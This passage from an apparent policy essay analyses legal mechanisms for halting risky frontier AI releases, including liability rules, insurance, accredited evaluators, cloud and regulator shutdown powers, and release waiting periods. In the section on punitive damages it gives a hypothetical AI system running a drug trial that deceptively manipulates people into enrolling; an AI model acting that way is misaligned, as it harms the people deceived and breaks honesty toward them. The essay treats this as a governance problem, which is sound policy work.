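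Barring competitors from ordering halts is simpler, but a rival could pay someone else to request one. The rival would keep its $800 million, minus the fee, and the developer could collect nothing from a stand-in with no savings. Competitors are also well placed to notice danger, as Amazon's researchers were with Fable 5. The law could forbid competitors to order halts but let them pass their evidence to others, and it could require anyone who orders a halt to disclose who is funding them.

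A shorter halt reduces all the gains and losses, but it doesn't change who comes out ahead if they grow in proportion to the halt's length. They probably don't, since few customers would switch suppliers over a week's delay. If a one-week halt gained the rival only $20 million and cost it $70 million in damages, the rival would not seek the halt.

If a public fund pays the damages, halts are free for anyone who requests one. An industry fund is not much better at deterring rivals. If five leading developers, including the rival, split the bill equally, the rival would contribute $120 million and gain $800 million from the halt.

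### When the damages are more than anyone can pay

A person cannot lose more than they have, so damages beyond that amount do not deter them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. People in this position are too willing to start dangerous activities and take too little care when doing them.

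Suppose the developer in the example has $20 billion. Its expected bill for a disaster is 2% of that, or $400 million, although the expected harm is $2 billion. Pausing for 60 days would cut the expected bill by $200 million but cost $600 million, so the developer does not pause. It would pause only if it had more than $60 billion to lose. A developer may be worth more than that on the stock market, but much of its value could vanish after a disaster.

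Shavell found this problem less severe under negligence, where a careful party owes nothing, than under strict liability. If courts treated the pause as reasonable care, the developer could avoid all expected damages by pausing, so it would pause if it had more than $30 billion, half the amount needed under strict liability.

The same reasoning applies to the halting party. Suppose a campaign group has $1 million and could have an expert check its evidence for $100,000. The check has an 8% chance of revealing a mistake in time for the group to drop its request. If the group pays for every false alarm, the check saves it $80,000 on average, so the group skips it. If careful groups owe nothing, the check could save the group almost $1 million.

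Neither rule does much to deter someone with no money. If the citizen had only $1,000 in savings, her expected loss under the original rule would be $980, slightly less than her $1,000 gain, so she would halt the release. Anyone equally poor who had a grudge against the developer might do the same.

Lawmakers could require halting parties to have a minimum amount of money, much as an injunction bond does. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep out parties who ought to take part, because they exclude anyone who could cover the average loss but not the worst one. Compulsory insurance avoids this, because the halting party pays only a premium. Insurers will charge careful parties less if they can judge the evidence for a halt, but if they can't, insured parties may be less careful than they would be with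 their own money at risk.

Under the original rule, a fair insurance premium for the citizen's halt would be $588 million, so insurance would not make the rule workable. If she were liable only for an unreasonable halt, and there was a 1% chance that a judge would find hers unreasonable, the premium would still be $6 million, so she would also need a cap on her liability.

### Separating what one side pays from what the other receives

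The halting party could pay a different amount from what the developer receives. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, analysed this idea for accidents. They would make the injurer pay as much as possible, give the victim less, and have the state take the difference. Fewer victims would sue, which would save legal costs, but the higher payment would keep injurers just as careful. Some American states already divided punitive damages this way. In Florida, for example, the plaintiff kept 40%.

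For very large harms, the victim should receive more than the injurer pays. The injurer cannot pay more than it can afford, but a larger award makes the victim more likely to sue, which gives the injurer another reason to be careful.

An AI law could make an outsider who wrongly halts a release pay more or less than the developer receives. A rival that halted a safe release might pay $1.4 billion, its own gain plus the developer's loss, of which the developer would receive $600 million. A citizen might pay $1 million, and a public fund would pay the developer the other $599 million. This is more flexible than a paid injunction like the one in *Spur*, where the feedlot could receive only what Webb paid.

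Polinsky and Che warn that people may invent harms when the award is larger than what the defendant pays. A developer whose model was running late could ask a friend to halt it, reimburse the friend's $1 million payment and claim $600 million from the fund. To prevent this, the fund should cover only documented losses, and perhaps only part of them.

Cases also become harder to settle. A developer that expects $600 million at trial will not accept $1 million from the citizen, and she has no reason to offer more. The fund would have to contribute too, which Polinsky and Che think can be worthwhile if a court can supervise the settlement.

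### Who could hold the right

A good holder would understand the model, gain nothing from a needless halt and still have something to lose from a careless one.

Among outsiders, independent evaluators probably know the most. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but Perez points out that this access depends on contracts, not law. A developer might not invite back an evaluator that halted a release. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five organizations to verify AI models, but they cannot inspect a developer without its consent. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can formally warn the authorities about a model, but they cannot demand access or order anything themselves. A stop right would be of little use to these evaluators without a legal right to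 test the model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers would volunteer for certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Lawmakers could also give these bodies the right to halt developers. Developers might then avoid the certifiers most likely to use that right, so the government would have to check for missed dangers as well as needless halts. It could withdraw a careless certifier's authorization, which would be a serious penalty even for an organization that could never pay $600 million in damages.

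Insurers have money at stake, but usually too little to justify the risk of calling a halt. If an insurer covered the first $2 billion of harm, the halt in the example would save it only $20 million on average, so it would not risk having to pay the developer $600 million. Few policies even that large exist yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit cover for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate. Most of the risk now falls under older policies whose premiums don't account for it, and insurers have begun to exclude it. Insurers may also trust their customers too much. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

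Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialized insurer that would cover a few leading developers against catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout expects that it would not form unless the law required developers to buy such cover. A mutual would have more at stake than an ordinary insurer and could insist on seeing its members' test results. It might not need a stop right, because it could make a pause a condition of cover. But its members would be competitors, and they might try to use the mutual to delay one another.

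Cloud companies can act quickly because many developers train and run models on their servers. Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at the servers, the chips or the power supply. A cloud company may know how much computing power a customer uses but not whether the customer's model could help someone make a pathogen. The company also loses revenue when it halts a customer, unless it sells a competing model and gains from the halt. Perez would let a regulator order these companies to interrupt specific activity in an emergency. Each order would soon expire unless the regulator renewed it on fresh evidence. Cloud companies still could not stop copies that people had already downloaded to their own machines.

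An accredited evaluator with guaranteed access seems the most promising private holder of the power to halt a developer. If it halted one wrongly, it could owe damages up to a cap it can afford and risk losing its accreditation, and a fund could cover the rest of the developer's loss.

### What a lost lead is worth

The developer's $600 million loss would be hard to prove. Its accounts would include the cost of idle staff and chips, but most of the loss might come from spending less time as the market leader.

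Suppose the new model would earn $10 million more a day while it was ahead than after a rival matched it. A 60-day halt costs the developer $600 million if rivals need at least 60 days to catch up. If a rival would have launched an equally good model after 20 days, the lead was worth only $200 million.

A court that assesses damages later will know when the rivals launched. It will still have to decide whether the halt affected their timing, since a rival might have hurried to exploit it or slowed down because of it. Sales after the developer's earlier launches could help establish the daily figure, as prescription data did in the Emozul case. The court should also deduct sales that the halt delayed but did not prevent.

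Another option is to have developers declare in advance how much a day's delay would cost them and pay a proportional levy into the compensation fund. Doubling the declared cost would double both the levy and the possible compensation. This would discourage developers from exaggerating, unless they thought a halt was more likely than the levy rate implied.

### Halts that serve a rival state

A foreign government might want to delay another country's leading developer for military or political reasons. If it valued a 60-day delay at $5 billion, damages of $600 million would not deter it, and it might have no commercial gain for a court to take away. It could also work through a local campaign group with little money, perhaps without the group's knowledge, by supplying fake test results or real ones its spies had stolen.

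Disclosing funding would catch only the clumsier attempts. It would be better to have a neutral expert repeat the test within days. If the expert also gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the evidence is good no matter who supplied it. The halt order needs checking too. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks it to stop is open to hijacking.

Foreign developers can also make a halt less useful. Suppose one might publish a similar model within the 60 days, so that the halt prevents only a quarter of the expected harm instead of half. The halt's benefit then falls to $500 million, less than its $600 million cost.

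### Making developers pay afterwards

If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they might pause without anyone forcing them to. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central, whereas other scholars see it mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI to a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, however careful the owner was. Such strict liability would leave the decision to pause with developers, who know their own models best.

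In the example, however, the developer would pause under strict liability only if it had more than $60 billion to lose. Weil would therefore add punitive damages after a near miss, an incident that does limited harm but suggests the developer was risking a catastrophe. For instance, an AI system running a drug trial might manipulate people into joining after failing to find enough volunteers honestly. If some of them suffered serious side effects, the company responsible would pay for their injuries and for the larger risk it took in using a system that deceives people.

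This works only if near misses are common enough. A developer with $20 billion expects to pay $400 million of the $2 billion in expected harm, which leaves $1.6 billion uncovered. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, with a 20% chance of happening, punitive damages of $8 billion would cover the gap. If they are only as likely as the disaster, the damages would have to be $80 billion, which the developer does not have. Near misses would have to be at least four times as likely as the disaster for the developer to be able to pay enough.

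Weil accepts this limit. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also conceded that developers might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. Courts would have to concentrate punitive damages on incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, and those incidents are hard to identify when no such catastrophe has happened.

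The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, adopts strict liability without the punitive damages. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. They would have to pay if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

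The bill does not require insurance either, so a developer with $20 billion would still treat a $100 billion disaster as a $20 billion one. Shavell's analysis favours a negligence rule for such a developer. But the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) objects that victims can hardly prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. A compromise would be to presume the developer negligent unless it proves otherwise, much as Japan does with people who arrest ships.

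The bill lets a state's attorney general seek an injunction, but it would not help anyone stop a release. It creates no duty to test a model before release, so it is unclear what the developer would be violating until the model hurt someone.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets similar thresholds for catastrophic harm but would instead protect developers from liability if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A protected developer would expect to pay nothing for the disaster in the example, so it would have no financial reason to pause, which strengthens the case for letting someone else stop it.

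### A regulator's switch

A company loses money when it shuts down its own model, so it may hesitate in an emergency. A regulator could have the power to shut the model down instead, and the company could claim damages if the regulator misused it. As with other government halts, damages would have to be limited to shutdowns that were unreasonable or too broad, because a regulator that had to pay for every false alarm would rarely act.

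Perez describes proposals for chips that would stop working unless their manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorization. A regulator that did nothing would then halt any model running on them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company could claim damages for a late renewal, since nobody would have ordered the halt.

### Waiting before irreversible steps

Perez also suggests a waiting period between an instruction to an AI agent and its irreversible effect. A bank would hold an agent's transfer for a time, and a deleted file would stay recoverable, so that an authorized person could intervene. Perez would limit the rule to actions harmful enough to justify the delay and make exceptions where delay would be dangerous.

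Lawmakers could extend the idea to published models by requiring developers to announce a release 14 days in advance. Developers could plan around the wait, and it would put those under the same law at little disadvantage to one another. A rival could not misuse the rule, because it would apply to every release, not just those the rival picked.

But harmless releases would have to wait too. At $10 million a day, the wait would cost $140 million per release. If there were 20 releases a year and only one was as risky as the example, the waits would cost $2.8 billion in total, compared with $600 million for a single well-chosen halt. If planning ahead cut the cost of each wait by nine-tenths, the total would fall to $280 million.

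The university laboratory would then have two weeks to examine Friday's model instead of a few days. But it would need access to the model during that time, and someone would need the power to extend the wait if the results were alarming.
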